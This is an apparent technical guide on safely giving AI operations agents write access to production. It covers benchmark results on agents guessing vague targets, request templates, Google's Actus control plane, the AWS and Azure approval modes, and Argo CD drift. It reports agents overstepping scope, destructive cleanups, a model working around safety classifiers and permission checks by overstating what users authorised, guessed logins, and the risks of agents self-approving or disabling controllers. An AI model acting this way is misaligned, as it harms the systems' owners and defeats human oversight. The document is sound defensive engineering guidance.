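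A pipeline may take a minute or more to start, which is too slow for some emergencies but acceptable for a planned drain. The team could begin with two or three operations that people now run by hand, and give each its own workflow with fixed parameters. A general workflow that accepts any shell command would be quicker to write, but its approvers would have to understand every command an agent might submit.

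## Writing the request so that the agent acts on the right target

People often tell an agent what to do in a sentence or two of chat, and the agent fills in whatever the request leaves out. If the agent responds with a pull request, a reviewer who knows the system can tell from the diff if it picked the wrong service. A pod deletion or a cache purge has no diff. The approver sees the exact command sent to the gateway and perhaps a preview, but neither shows which pod the requester meant, so the request has to define most of the scope.

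Suppose an engineer at the shop writes:

> The Terraform lock is stuck again. Can you clear it so the deploy can go out?

The agent finds two locks more than half an hour old. A crashed CI job left one in staging, and the engineer means that one. The other is in production and belongs to a run that is still creating a database. If the agent removes the production lock, a second run can start before the first finishes, and the two may overwrite each other's records in Terraform's state file.

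A colleague who saw both locks would probably ask which one to clear, but agents often guess. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes this to training, which mainly teaches models to answer questions and does little to teach them when to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier test in which agents tended to invent missing tool arguments. According to *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), prompting alone rarely removes the habit.

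### How UnderSpecBench tests vague requests

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this guessing on operations work. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 task families, each modelled on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. They include purging one path of static files from a cache, deleting a pod that keeps crashing, removing a stale workspace lock and rolling back a staging release.

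Each family has 32 versions of the same request, which makes 2,208 prompts. The versions differ in three ways:

- **Intent** has four levels, from a fully stated action to wording that leaves the agent to work out what the user wants done.
- **Target** also has four levels. The clearest gives the object's full, unique name, and the vaguest uses phrases such as "the old one" that fit several objects.
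- **Blast radius** has two levels. The request places the operation either on a contained system or on a shared or production one, where a mistake would affect others and nobody could undo it.

The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same in all 32 versions, so differences in behaviour should come from the wording.

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model's commands. Each run took place in an isolated container with confirmation prompts switched off. A script compared the state before and after the run and checked the logged commands. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent did the intended action and nothing more. It counted as an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object or went further than necessary. For example, an agent that cleared the whole cache to refresh one path would have overstepped, even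 though it refreshed the path.

### What the agents did

All columns except the fifth are percentages of all runs.

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, as a share of acted runs | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 58.5 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 25.3 | 32.2 | 56.0 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 55.8 | 1.7 |
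| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 55.8 | 44.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 15.5 | 32.6 | 67.8 | 31.8 |

The paper's abstract says that 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs crossed a boundary, but that range counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the share was 27.0 to 46.3 percent. The higher range is more relevant to an approver, who sees a command only after the agent has decided to act.

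DeepSeek-v4 almost always acted, so it had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps. Counting only completed tasks would have made it look like the best choice.

The next table shows how each kind of vagueness changed the results across all five combinations. Each cell gives the rate for the clearest wording, then for the vaguest, except for blast radius, where it gives the rate for the contained system, then for the shared one.

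| What varied | Agent acted | Safe success among acted runs | Wrong target among acted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% |
| Target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% |
| Blast radius | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% |

A vague target did by far the most damage. Part of the fall to 8.6 percent follows from the design, because an agent that picks one of several matching objects can be right only by luck. It matters more that agents still acted in 59.5 percent of these runs. Together, the two rates suggest that agents overstepped in about 54 percent of all runs with the vaguest target, compared with about 23 percent when the request named the object exactly.

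Agents still made errors when requests named the target exactly. Among runs with the clearest target in which the agent acted, it changed the wrong object in 9.6 percent and exceeded the necessary scope in 31.4 percent. Some of those requests were vague about the action, which may partly explain these rates. A request should still specify the scope of the action as well as its target.

The agents were hardly more careful when told in the request that the operation was on a shared or production system. Ji and colleagues tested only two levels of blast radius, so this is a weaker test than the other two, but the difference was close to zero for every combination. Writing "careful, this is production" is therefore unlikely to help much.

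Agents also exceeded the necessary scope more often on some types of system than on others. They did so in 77.2 percent of runs on infrastructure tasks, which include the stale lock, and in 59.8 percent on deployment and traffic tasks, which include the purge, the pod deletion and the rollback. On the other seven types of system, such as issue trackers and build folders, the rate ranged from 14.4 to 37.6 percent. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that commands to running systems often pass through shared mechanisms such as routing or quotas, so a change meant for one object affects others.

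### How far the results carry over

UnderSpecBench used small or older models, and no person could stop a command. Git and make were real, but `kubectl` and other heavy tools were imitations. A script produced 31 of the 32 versions of each request by swapping phrases, so some may read less naturally than a colleague's message. The combined figures give extra weight to DeepSeek-v4, the model most likely to act.

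The paper also has some internal inconsistencies. The percentages for safe successes, oversteps and runs in which the agent did neither should add up to 100, but in the published table they add up to between 115 and 121. The first two columns match the action rates reported separately, so the error is probably in the third, which the results above don't depend on. The paper lists seven task families for the infrastructure group in one place and three in another, which makes the 77.2 percent figure less certain.

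Larger models guess too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. The request was ambiguous in 45 of the 201 tasks, for example because it matched two emails with the same subject. The models' instructions were to ask a short question in such cases, but they made a change without asking in 38.8 percent of runs on these tasks. The rate ranged from 20.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2 percent for DeepSeek V3.2.

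Guessing was much more common when the possible target belonged to an email thread or a recurring series (76.1 percent) than when it stood alone (10.6 percent). Production resources usually have many similar links to other resources. The 38.8 percent may be slightly too high, because human reviewers agreed that a question was necessary in only 10 of the 13 ambiguous tasks they checked.

AI companies now publish tests of destructive behaviour, and most recent results show improvement. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of third-party notes on an Anthropic system card, lists failure rates of 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 percent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview on a test of destructive actions in production. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than with Opus 4.7.

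OpenAI's results got worse before they got better. The GPT-5.5 system card describes a test of whether a model preserves users' changes and avoids accidental destruction. The commentator thezvi notes in *GPT-5.6* that the next model did worse on it. The security company NeuralTrust reports that one of the incidents OpenAI disclosed for GPT-5.6 was a destructive cleanup on machines the user hadn't named. OpenAI reports that on a newer test with hard or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

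The companies ran these tests themselves, and as described, none of the tests varies how precisely the user names the target. They show that newer models destroy less, but not whether the models have stopped guessing. One recent result suggests that they still guess. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes desktop tasks that began at a login page without giving the model a password. Every Claude model tested, including Mythos 5.1, tried to guess the login in every run. Anthropic found that some of its training tasks had rewarded such guessing.

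### A request template

A good request closes the gaps before the agent can fill them. The template below has five fields:

| Field | What to write | What the agent might otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | The exact ID, copied from the live system | Pick another object that fits the description |
| Environment | The account, cluster or workspace | Use whichever one it is connected to |
| Permitted operation | One action, and how many times it may run | Choose its own way of reaching the goal |
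| Limit | The largest acceptable effect, and what must stay unchanged | Fix related problems as well |
| Stop condition | The facts that must hold, and whom to ask if they don't | Adapt the plan and carry on |

The engineer's request about the lock could then read:

```text
Resource:     Terraform lock 9db590f1-b6fe-c5f2-2678-8804f089deba
Environment:  workspace shop-network-staging
Operation:    request one terraform force-unlock for this lock
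Limit:        one lock. Don't start a deploy, edit the state
              or use -lock=false.
Stop and ask: if the current lock has another ID, if CI job 8817
              is still running, or if the command fails.
              Ask in #shop-operations.
```

The original request also included "so the deploy can go out". An agent could reasonably read this as permission to start the deploy, or to run Terraform with `-lock=false`, which ignores locks. The new version omits the goal and names the one action the engineer wants. Including the goal can still be useful, as long as the permitted operation is explicit.

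The agent reads the current lock and checks whether job 8817 has ended. If both match the request, it asks the gateway to run the command. If a colleague has since cleared the old lock and started a new run in staging, the new lock has a different ID, and the agent should stop.

People often don't know the exact ID when they notice a problem. They can begin with a request that only reads:

> List every Terraform lock with its ID, workspace, age and the job that holds it. Change nothing.

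The engineer then sees both locks and chooses one. Copying the ID from Terraform's output is safer than copying it from the agent's summary. The engineer should also read any template the agent fills in before approving it, because a full ID makes a wrong guess look more convincing.

Nobody seems to have tested this exact template. UnderSpecBench gives strong support for including the resource field and some support for stating the operation. The case for the limit and the stop condition rests more on reasoning about how the agents failed. Filling in the fields takes a minute or two, which is reasonable for a production command but too long for listing pods.

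### Getting the agent to ask

The stop condition works only if the agent can ask questions and tends to do so. In UnderSpecBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both harnesses, and DeepSeek-v4 hardly ever did. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in Codex but 10.5 percent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run and left the user with neither a result nor a question. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing a tool for it, but they didn't test this.

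Agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, probably because "which of these two locks?" is an easy question to form. They asked less often when the intent was least clear than when it was one level clearer, and a larger blast radius made little difference to how often they asked. A requester therefore can't rely on the agent to notice that an operation is dangerous and check first.

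Telling an agent to confirm every change can make it complete fewer tasks. In a smaller experiment in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a confirmation policy reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent for three models, but the share of tasks they completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Confirming every change would also add to the approval fatigue seen with permission prompts. A few specific stop conditions should produce fewer and more useful questions.

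A scheduled agent may have nobody to answer its questions. In that case, the request should tell it to post the question somewhere and end the run, because an agent that waits an hour and then continues without an answer is still guessing.

A team can test its own setup by creating two stale locks in a test environment and asking the agent to "clear the stuck lock". The team should repeat the test several times, and again after each change of model or harness.

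### Why a written prohibition is not a limit

The instruction "Don't touch production" has the same weakness as the written rule that failed at PocketOS, because it never reaches the cloud provider. Such rules help, but in the office tests 29 to 48 percent of the unauthorised changes remained even with the confirmation policy.

Newer models follow such rules better. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 significantly less likely to ignore explicit constraints than the company's other recent models. But its monitoring also caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, and others in which it started sub-agents with permission checks disabled, made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. Even at that rate, a team whose agents work on production all day would need another safeguard.

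A prohibition also covers only what its writer thought of. An engineer who writes "don't delete the production lock" may not think to forbid bypassing it with `-lock=false`. Naming the one permitted operation covers more cases, but it is still a written instruction and doesn't block the agent from running other operations.

Ji and colleagues recommend enforcing boundaries below the agent, where they don't depend on its cooperation. Much of this is simple for the stale lock. Terraform's `force-unlock` already requires the lock's ID and rejects one that doesn't match. The gateway can use a credential that works only for the staging workspace, and offer `force-unlock` as a fixed operation without extra flags. The gateway can also itself check the status of job 8817 just before running the command.

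If the engineer enters the request's five fields directly into the gateway, the gateway can compare the lock ID in the request with the one in the agent's command and reject the command if they differ. The approver sees both on the same page. The agent must not be able to edit the engineer's entry, or it could change the request to match its guess.

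## Acting during an incident

A precise request takes a minute or two to write, and an approval can take several more. During an outage, customers are waiting in the meantime, so the team has to decide how much checking is worth the delay.

Suppose the shop's checkout starts timing out at noon. That morning someone merged a change that cut each pod's database connection limit from 20 to 2. Nobody noticed while traffic was low, but now requests pile up waiting for a connection. An agent that can read the logs and the repository finds the change within two minutes. The team can fix the problem with a fast-tracked commit, a prewritten playbook or a free-form command.

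### One outage, three ways to act

For a fast-tracked commit, the agent opens a pull request that restores the value to 20. The on-call engineer approves it at once, CI runs only the checks that catch a broken file, and someone starts the sync by hand. This might take eight minutes, mostly for running the checks and replacing the pods. Some teams also trigger the pull request automatically. AWS describes a version-upgrade pipeline in which a failed deployment triggers a pull request with a fix.

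A playbook is a written procedure for a common problem, with blanks for details such as the name of the service. The shop's restart playbook could look like this:

```yaml
name: restart-service
parameters:
  service: one of web, search, payments
check before: no release in progress, database healthy
run: kubectl rollout restart deployment/SERVICE -n production
check after: error rate below 1% within 5 minutes
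if not: stop and call the on-call engineer
```

The team reviewed this file weeks ago, so the engineer only has to judge whether a restart makes sense and whether `web` is the right service. The restart takes about two minutes and clears the waiting requests. Checkout then works for perhaps ten minutes, until requests pile up again because each pod still has only two connections.

Break-glass access lets an engineer skip the normal approval and run any command, such as:

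```bash
kubectl set env deployment/web DB_POOL_SIZE=20 -n production
```

Checkout recovers in about two minutes, but nobody else has checked the command. If the engineer types 200 instead of 20, the pods could use up the database's connections and take down every service that depends on it. The repository still contains the value 2, so the controller may undo the fix.

| Route | Takes effect in | Review | Left to clean up |
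|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-tracked commit | About 8 minutes | One engineer and CI check a one-line diff | Nothing |
| Playbook | About 2 minutes | The team reviews the procedure beforehand, and an engineer confirms the service | The cause of the outage |
| Free command | About 2 minutes | None until afterwards | A matching commit, a review of the session, and the emergency access itself |

The times are estimates for this invented outage. Here the team should restart the service and open the pull request at the same time, so customers can check out while the commit goes through. The free-form command would save six minutes over the commit alone, but the restart already lets customers check out during most of that time. Break-glass access is worth its risks when the repository's host is down or no playbook fits the failure.

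### Break-glass access and agents

An agent can draft an emergency command, but a person should run it. Requests tend to be vague during an outage, and agents often guess when a request is vague. Break-glass access removes the checks that would catch a wrong guess about the target.

Agents also seem to do much of their damage during repair work. The research survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cites a study by Al Hasan and Biswas that confirmed 547 safety failures of coding agents, over 65 percent of which happened during bug fixing or setup. This figure gives no reason to relax the rules for repairs, though it doesn't prove that repairs are riskier than other work, because people often use coding agents for these tasks.

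The engineer should open the emergency session in a terminal that the agent can't use. Otherwise the agent may inherit the login, as in the Kiro outage. The credential should expire by itself after an hour or so, because people forget to revoke it once the service is back. The agent can keep its read-only access and draft the matching commit while the engineer works.

### Writing an urgent commit safely

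An engineer who approves a commit during an outage probably reads it quickly, so the agent's edit has to be right. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) tested whether models can apply a known, correct change to a Kubernetes file. Each of the 83 tasks changed a single value, such as a memory limit. Two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, tried each task five times with each method, for 415 runs per model and method.

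When the models rewrote the whole file, Flash got 2.4 percent of runs right and changed unrelated lines in the rest. Sonnet got 97.6 percent right. It failed ten times, on six tasks that it completed correctly in other attempts, so a single successful trial would not have revealed the problem.

The models also wrote diffs for a separate tool to apply. A strict tool accepted only 2.7 percent of Sonnet's diffs, mostly because the line numbers were wrong. GNU patch, a standard tool that tolerates such errors, accepted 96.4 percent, but 14.0 percent of all the diffs produced a wrong file without an error message. That share rose to 20.2 percent when the tool ignored differences in spacing. A tool that located the lines by their content and refused unclear cases applied 67.5 percent of the diffs, all correctly.

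A reviewer could easily miss a misapplied diff. A file that describes ten services may contain the line `cpu: 100m` ten times, with nearly identical lines around it. If the edit changes the wrong service, the few lines in the pull request may still look correct.

Davineni's alternative is for the model to name the field and the new value, and for ordinary code to edit the file. For the shop's outage, the agent would submit something like this:

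```yaml
kind: Deployment
name: web
field_path: spec.template.spec.containers.web.env.DB_POOL_SIZE.value
new_value: "20"
reason: Checkout requests are waiting for a database connection
```

The program finds the `web` deployment in the repository, follows the path to the old value, and replaces only that value's characters, leaving comments, spacing and every other setting unchanged. The same request always produces the same diff. If the program can't find the field, or finds several candidates and can't tell which one applies, it rejects the request. Otherwise, it opens a pull request, but it has no code to merge it.

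This method was correct in all 415 runs, which was expected because the program makes no model call and the test supplied the right field. Davineni also tried harder cases and found one gap. YAML, the format of these files, lets one value refer to another through an alias. The program followed the alias and edited the wrong line instead of refusing.

About 80 of the 83 tasks used the same file, so the failure rates may differ on other files. The results are still a good reason not to let a tolerant patch tool apply a model's diffs unattended. They don't show that Davineni's method beats the way agents usually edit, because the comparison left out search-and-replace edits, which many coding agents use.

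The method can change only single values that already exist, such as replica counts, program versions, resource limits and environment variables. It can't add a container or edit the templates from which some teams generate their Kubernetes files. But many emergency fixes change only a single value, so the reviewer can concentrate on whether the new value is right.

### How Google's agents handle an incident

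Google's site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep its services running, began with agents that mostly read data. In the Google podcast episode *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, Haria says that the agents' ability to make changes is very restricted and that they ask a person for permission. Llamas explains that "production is not a sandbox". An agent that decides to drain every data centre at once will do it.

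An agent with read-only access can still save time, because an engineer typically needs three or four minutes to get to a desk after an alert. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes agents that can't change production but start investigating before the engineer arrives. Within about two minutes, the agents search monitoring data, logs, recent changes and the connections between services, then attach their findings to the alert with links to the sources.

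*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes an incident in which an agent also proposes a fix. The agent chooses from a closed set of mitigations, such as draining traffic, rolling back, restarting or adding capacity. It recommends a playbook named `borg_task_restart`, which resembles a pod restart, and fills in the details from the alert. A policy layer can reject a command that is wrong for the moment, such as a global restart at peak traffic. The engineer approves the restart, but it fails.

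The agent then notices that other jobs in the same cluster are healthy, which suggests the fault is in the service's own program or settings. In under two minutes, it traces the fault to a recent configuration change and writes a commit that reverts it. The engineer reviews the commit and waits for the normal rollout. This sequence, a quick playbook followed by a reviewed fix, suits the shop's outage.

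Google calls the incident "a real (simulated) outage", despite the article's title. The alert arrives at 11 AM in the story but at 3 AM in the conclusion, and the article doesn't include the recovery time. It shows how the tools fit together, but not how well they work under pressure. Unlike the shop's playbooks, Google's contain instructions that the system composes when the agent needs them, so nobody has reviewed that exact text in advance.

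### Separating the agent that decides from the one that acts

Google's AI Operator goes further than the agent in the walk-through. It investigates alerts by itself and chooses a mitigation. An engineer must approve the mitigation for critical operations, but AI Operator acts alone in minor incidents.

It doesn't run commands itself, however. It sends each request to a separate system called Actus, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe as a control plane for all autonomous production changes:

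1. Actus offers AI Operator a list of permitted tools, filtered for the situation.
2. AI Operator picks one, and Actus turns the request into a concrete plan.
3. Actus does a dry run, confirms that the action belongs to an open incident, and looks for other actions in progress. This last check might catch the two simultaneous drains that KedgeFlow can't yet prevent.
4. If everything looks normal, Actus carries out the plan. If the risk is high, it sends the request to a person.
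5. Actus keeps checking the infrastructure to see whether the mitigation worked.

An action's risk depends partly on when it is taken. Draining a cell, which here means taking part of a service out of the load balancer, is usually low-risk but can be dangerous at a regional traffic peak. Google's risk assessment therefore includes current deployments, other incidents, the time of day and how much more unreliability the service's error budget allows. Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause all agents' actions or withdraw the agents' permission to act on their own.

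Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that this separation keeps fixed rules in control of production, however quickly the models change. Actus has the same purpose as Google's older Tool Proxy, but it can also change whether an action needs approval depending on the state of production. The separation doesn't correct a wrong diagnosis. If AI Operator misdiagnoses a problem and tries to restart a healthy service, the restart may still pass Actus's checks.

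Google tries to reduce that risk through progressive authorisation, which means that an agent starts with human approval and gains independence one type of incident at a time. Google defines five levels:

| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing beyond ordinary tools | Investigate, decide and act |
| L1 | Investigates and suggests | Decide and act |
| L2 | Investigates and carries out the approved fix | Approve each fix |
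| L3 | Acts alone in specific, well-defined cases | Handle new or complex problems |
| L4 | Handles a whole incident, including further attempts | Set the limits |

To move up, the agent has to match fixes that engineers have verified. It must name the exact program and version to roll back, and a general suggestion to "rollback" counts as wrong. But verified fixes are hard to collect. On Google's podcast, Haria roughly estimated that in 99 percent of incidents nobody recorded what the on-call engineer did to fix the problem. A company with ten outages a year will never collect enough cases to test an agent this way, so it has to rely on narrow permissions.

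Google's published time savings come from help with investigation. Suggesting a likely cause cut the average time to mitigation by 10 percent in a controlled comparison, and automatically assembled dashboards cut it by roughly 44 percent in the incidents they supported. The white paper reports that AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, but not how often it chose the right fix or made things worse. This evidence supports giving agents broad read access much more strongly than it supports letting them act.

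### What AWS's and Microsoft's agents may do

Other companies can buy similar agents, such as AWS's DevOps Agent. In December 2025, AWS advised customers to give it only read permissions. According to AWS's *Document history*, on 25 August 2026 the company documented "directed actions", which let the agent change a customer's systems. In December 2026, AWS added mitigation plans that an operator runs one stage at a time and can roll back. AWS has since made the product generally available as AWS Ops Agent, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026).

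In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) tested directed actions on two prepared faults. AWS's ready-made role for the agent permits almost everything except managing accounts and identities, but it only sets the upper limit on what the agent can be allowed to do. A person must approve each change, and AWS then issues a temporary credential for only that operation and its target.

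The agent is also limited to operations on a list that AWS maintains. In Takayama's first scenario, the fix was to restore a deleted firewall rule. The role permitted this, but AWS blocked it because the operation wasn't on the list. In the second scenario, the agent asked to add a missing network route, Takayama pressed "Approve", and the application recovered.

This is close to the exact-action approval that a command gateway provides, with the limit built into the credential. The approval step can be a weak point. According to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, the paused agent resumes when a message arrives with the decision "APPROVED" or "REJECTED", so a team should make sure that no agent has the right to send that message.

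Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can run in Review mode, where people approve each infrastructure change, or in Autonomous mode, where it acts immediately. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents. A new agent's general setting is Review, but a new incident response plan defaults to Autonomous, so a team that accepts the defaults may give the agent more freedom than it intended.

| | AWS | Azure, Review mode | Azure, Autonomous mode |
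|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without approval | Read-only actions | Read-only commands, and other actions such as emails | The same, plus infrastructure changes |
| Only proposes until approved | Every change it supports | Infrastructure changes | Nothing its own account permits |
| Refuses in any case | Deletions, changes to its own permission limits, and operations that pass a role to another service | Delete and remove commands, Key Vault commands, and changes to resources with a read-only lock | The same |
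| If it lacks permission | The operation fails | Asks to use an administrator's access | Asks to use an administrator's access |

The refusals to run delete commands are useful, but they don't cover every dangerous operation. In Azure's command-line tool, `az cdn endpoint purge` empties a cache but isn't a delete command, and neither is a change that scales a service down to zero.

The last row of the table matters most during an outage. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* explains that when Azure refuses a command from the agent's own account, an administrator sees a "Grant permissions" button. Clicking it makes the agent rerun the command with the administrator's credentials. This is quick and records who agreed, but it lets the agent past a limit that someone may have set on purpose. A tired engineer is likely to see the refusal as an obstacle. Teams could agree beforehand that a refused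 command goes to a second person.

Some vendors let agents propose actions but not take them on their own. Resolve AI's *Mitigation Actions* describes an agent that can suggest silencing an alert or reverting a commit but needs explicit approval for every action.

### Undoing a failed fix before trying another

First attempts to fix an incident often fail, and the changes they leave behind can cause the next outage. Suppose the shop's agent had first misread the problem and raised the checkout timeout from 5 to 60 seconds. Checkout would have stayed slow until the agent restored the connection limit. If nobody then reset the timeout, a fault at a payment provider the following month would make every customer wait a minute for an error message.

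An agent can avoid making an incident worse by recording the old value before each change, checking whether the service improved, and restoring the old value if it didn't. STRATUS, which Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, is a system of several agents for running cloud services. It has a safety property for this purpose called transactional no-regression. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* counts it among the properties that let a system roll back agents' actions. The name comes from databases, which undo the changes made by a failed transaction, and suggests that a failed repair shouldn't leave the service worse off.

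For repairs with several steps, *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a proposed design for systems run by agents, uses a 1987 method called a saga, in which every step has a compensating action that cancels it. If the repair fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order and then makes a new plan. The order matters if, for example, the agent moved all traffic to a second cluster and then shut down the pods in the first. It has to start those pods before it returns the traffic, or customers will reach an empty cluster. The system also tests each plan and its compensating actions in a sandbox beforehand, which is sensible because teams rarely run their undo steps otherwise.

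Google's AI Operator waits for a set time after a mitigation, then starts a new investigation if the alert persists. Google's scheme places trying alternatives and rolling back harmful actions at L4, one level above the one at which AI Operator handles minor incidents on its own.

Rolling back works well for settings, replica counts and traffic routes. It can't restore deleted rows that nobody copied, messages purged from a queue, or a revoked secret. A restarted pod loses anything held in memory, possibly including customers' shopping baskets. A purged cache refills, but the servers take extra load while it does.

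A change that looks reversible may not stay reversible. If other people merge fixes after a faulty release, rolling back to the version before it also removes those fixes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem and expect it to grow as AI speeds up development. They recommend switching off the faulty part with a setting, or letting an agent write a targeted patch. To undo a smaller change, the agent should restore only the value it changed, and only if the current value is still the one it set.

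### Should agents run reversible actions without approval?

The main argument for letting agents act without approval during an incident is that it saves time. If an agent finds a stuck service at 4 AM, waiting for someone to wake up and press "Approve" may do more harm than the restart could. The approval may also add little, since people accept nearly all the prompts they see. Kubernetes already restarts crashed programs without human approval. Papapanagiotou and colleagues add that Google is preparing for a fourfold increase in the pace of development, which would produce more incidents than people could handle one by one.

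However, reversing an action doesn't reverse its effects on customers. Sending traffic to an overloaded cluster for ten minutes loses orders, even if the agent then moves the traffic back. A restart can also destroy evidence of the cause. In the shop's outage, each restart would help for about ten minutes, so an agent free to restart the service could keep checkout half working all afternoon while nobody learned about the connection limit.

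Whether an agent should act alone depends largely on how often it is right. Suppose that acting alone saves four minutes each time the agent chooses correctly, and that it does so in nine incidents out of ten. Over ten incidents it saves 36 minutes, so acting alone is worthwhile only if the one wrong action causes less than 36 minutes of disruption. Restarting one healthy pod by mistake does almost no harm, but draining the wrong cluster at noon could cause hours of disruption. Without a measured error rate, a team should allow only actions whose worst result it could easily tolerate.

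A reasonable rule for the shop would let the agent restart one pod per service per hour if the service's other pods are healthy and no release is under way. A second alert within the hour would go to a person. With conditions this simple, an ordinary script may work just as well. In *AI in SRE*, another Google article, Malesevic and Heiser likewise see no need to replace automation that already works.

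Microsoft suggests starting in Review mode for two to four weeks and then switching the actions that people always approve to Autonomous. But people may approve a restart every time because it looks harmless. It would be better to record after each incident whether the proposed action fixed the fault, and to give the agent more freedom only for actions that did.

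## Handling drift after an agent changes a Git-managed system directly

A direct command can end an outage but leave the repository out of date. The controller still works from the old file, so it may undo the fix within seconds, or days later, after people have forgotten about it.

Suppose Git specifies 3 replicas for the shop's web service. At 14:00 checkout is slow, and an agent gets approval through the command gateway to run this:

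```bash
kubectl scale deployment/web --replicas=10 -n production
```

### Self-healing on and off

Argo CD's automated sync applies new commits. According to *Automated Sync Policy*, a change to the live cluster doesn't trigger it by default. A team that wants Argo CD to revert such changes must also turn on the self-healing setting.

| Time | Self-healing on | Self-healing off |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The command sets 10 replicas, and Kubernetes starts seven more pods | The same |
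| About 14:00:05 | Argo CD sets the number back to 3, and Kubernetes removes the seven pods | Argo CD marks the application "OutOfSync" and leaves it alone |
| 14:05 | Checkout is still slow | Ten pods share the traffic, and checkout is fast |
| 14:40 | No change | A colleague merges a new banner text |
| By 14:43 | No change | Argo CD syncs the commit and sets 3 replicas, and checkout slows down again |

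The revert comes quickly. Argo CD's *Reconcile Optimization* says that Argo CD refreshes an application whenever one of its resources changes, without waiting for the next regular check. The user guide gives a default delay of 5 seconds before self-healing tries again, while Argo CD's *argocd-application-controller Command Reference* gives a first wait of 2 seconds, which triples after each attempt up to five minutes. With either default, Argo CD will probably remove most of the new pods before they finish starting.

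With self-healing off, Argo CD attempts an automated sync only once for each commit, so the ten replicas remain until the next commit. That commit doesn't have to change the replica count, because the sync applies all of the application's files. Argo CD checks for new commits every 120 seconds, plus a random delay of up to 60 seconds, so it restores the old number within about three minutes of the merge. The colleague who changed the banner has little reason to suspect that the merge slowed down checkout.

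Flux reapplies each group of Kubernetes files at an interval the team sets. With a ten-minute interval, the agent's change would last ten minutes at most.

Self-healing is usually the better setting for a service that agents can change directly. It undoes an agent's mistakes as well as its fixes. When it undoes a useful fix, the person who approved the fix is still watching, so the team knows at once that the fix needs a commit.

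### When the agent sees its change disappear

The agent's command reported success, but when the agent checks the deployment, it finds three replicas. An agent that doesn't know about Argo CD may well conclude that the command failed and run it again. With the defaults in the command reference, Argo CD's wait before each revert would grow from 2 seconds to 6, 18, 54 and 162 seconds, and then to five minutes. The ten replicas would last longer after each attempt, so repeating the command would seem to work. Meanwhile, Kubernetes would keep starting and stopping seven pods on a service that is already in trouble. Single-use approvals help because a person has to approve each repeat.

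An agent that discovers the controller may try to switch it off. The command `argocd app set web --self-heal=false` is enough if the agent's account has permission to run it. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents do this, but the PocketOS agent also responded to an obstacle by working around it. Even a sensible repair can involve switching off automation, because Argo CD can't roll back an application while automated sync is on. The engineer or agent has to disable it first and can easily forget to enable it again.

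The agent should therefore be able to read Argo CD's Application objects, which hold each application's settings and status, but not edit them. This command, run as the agent, should return "no":

```bash
kubectl auth can-i patch applications.argoproj.io -n argocd
```

If the agent also has an Argo CD account, the team needs to check that account's rights separately.

The gateway can prevent much of the confusion. Argo CD marks the resources it manages, so the gateway can check for the mark and warn the approver that Argo CD will probably revert the change. The agent should also be instructed to stop and open a pull request if a change disappears. Instructing it to pause the controller instead would be worse and may not work. If a team generates its Application objects from a template called an ApplicationSet, editing the automated sync setting on one of those objects has no effect.

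### Letting two writers share a resource

Sometimes the number of replicas really does have to change faster than a pull request allows. The team can then hand over that one field and configure Argo CD to leave it alone. Argo CD's *Diffing Customization* describes the first part of this configuration:

```yaml
spec:
  ignoreDifferences:
    - group: apps
      kind: Deployment
      name: web
      jsonPointers:
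        - /spec/replicas
  syncPolicy:
    syncOptions:
      - RespectIgnoreDifferences=true
```

The last line is easy to forget, but without it the next commit could still set the service back to 3 replicas. The training site KodeKloud recommends including it because Argo CD has to ignore the field when it syncs as well as when it compares.

Ignoring a field also removes it from review. If someone scales the web service to 0 replicas, Argo CD will still report it as "Synced". If a later commit changes the replica count in Git from 3 to 5, the reviewer will approve a change that has no effect on the running service.

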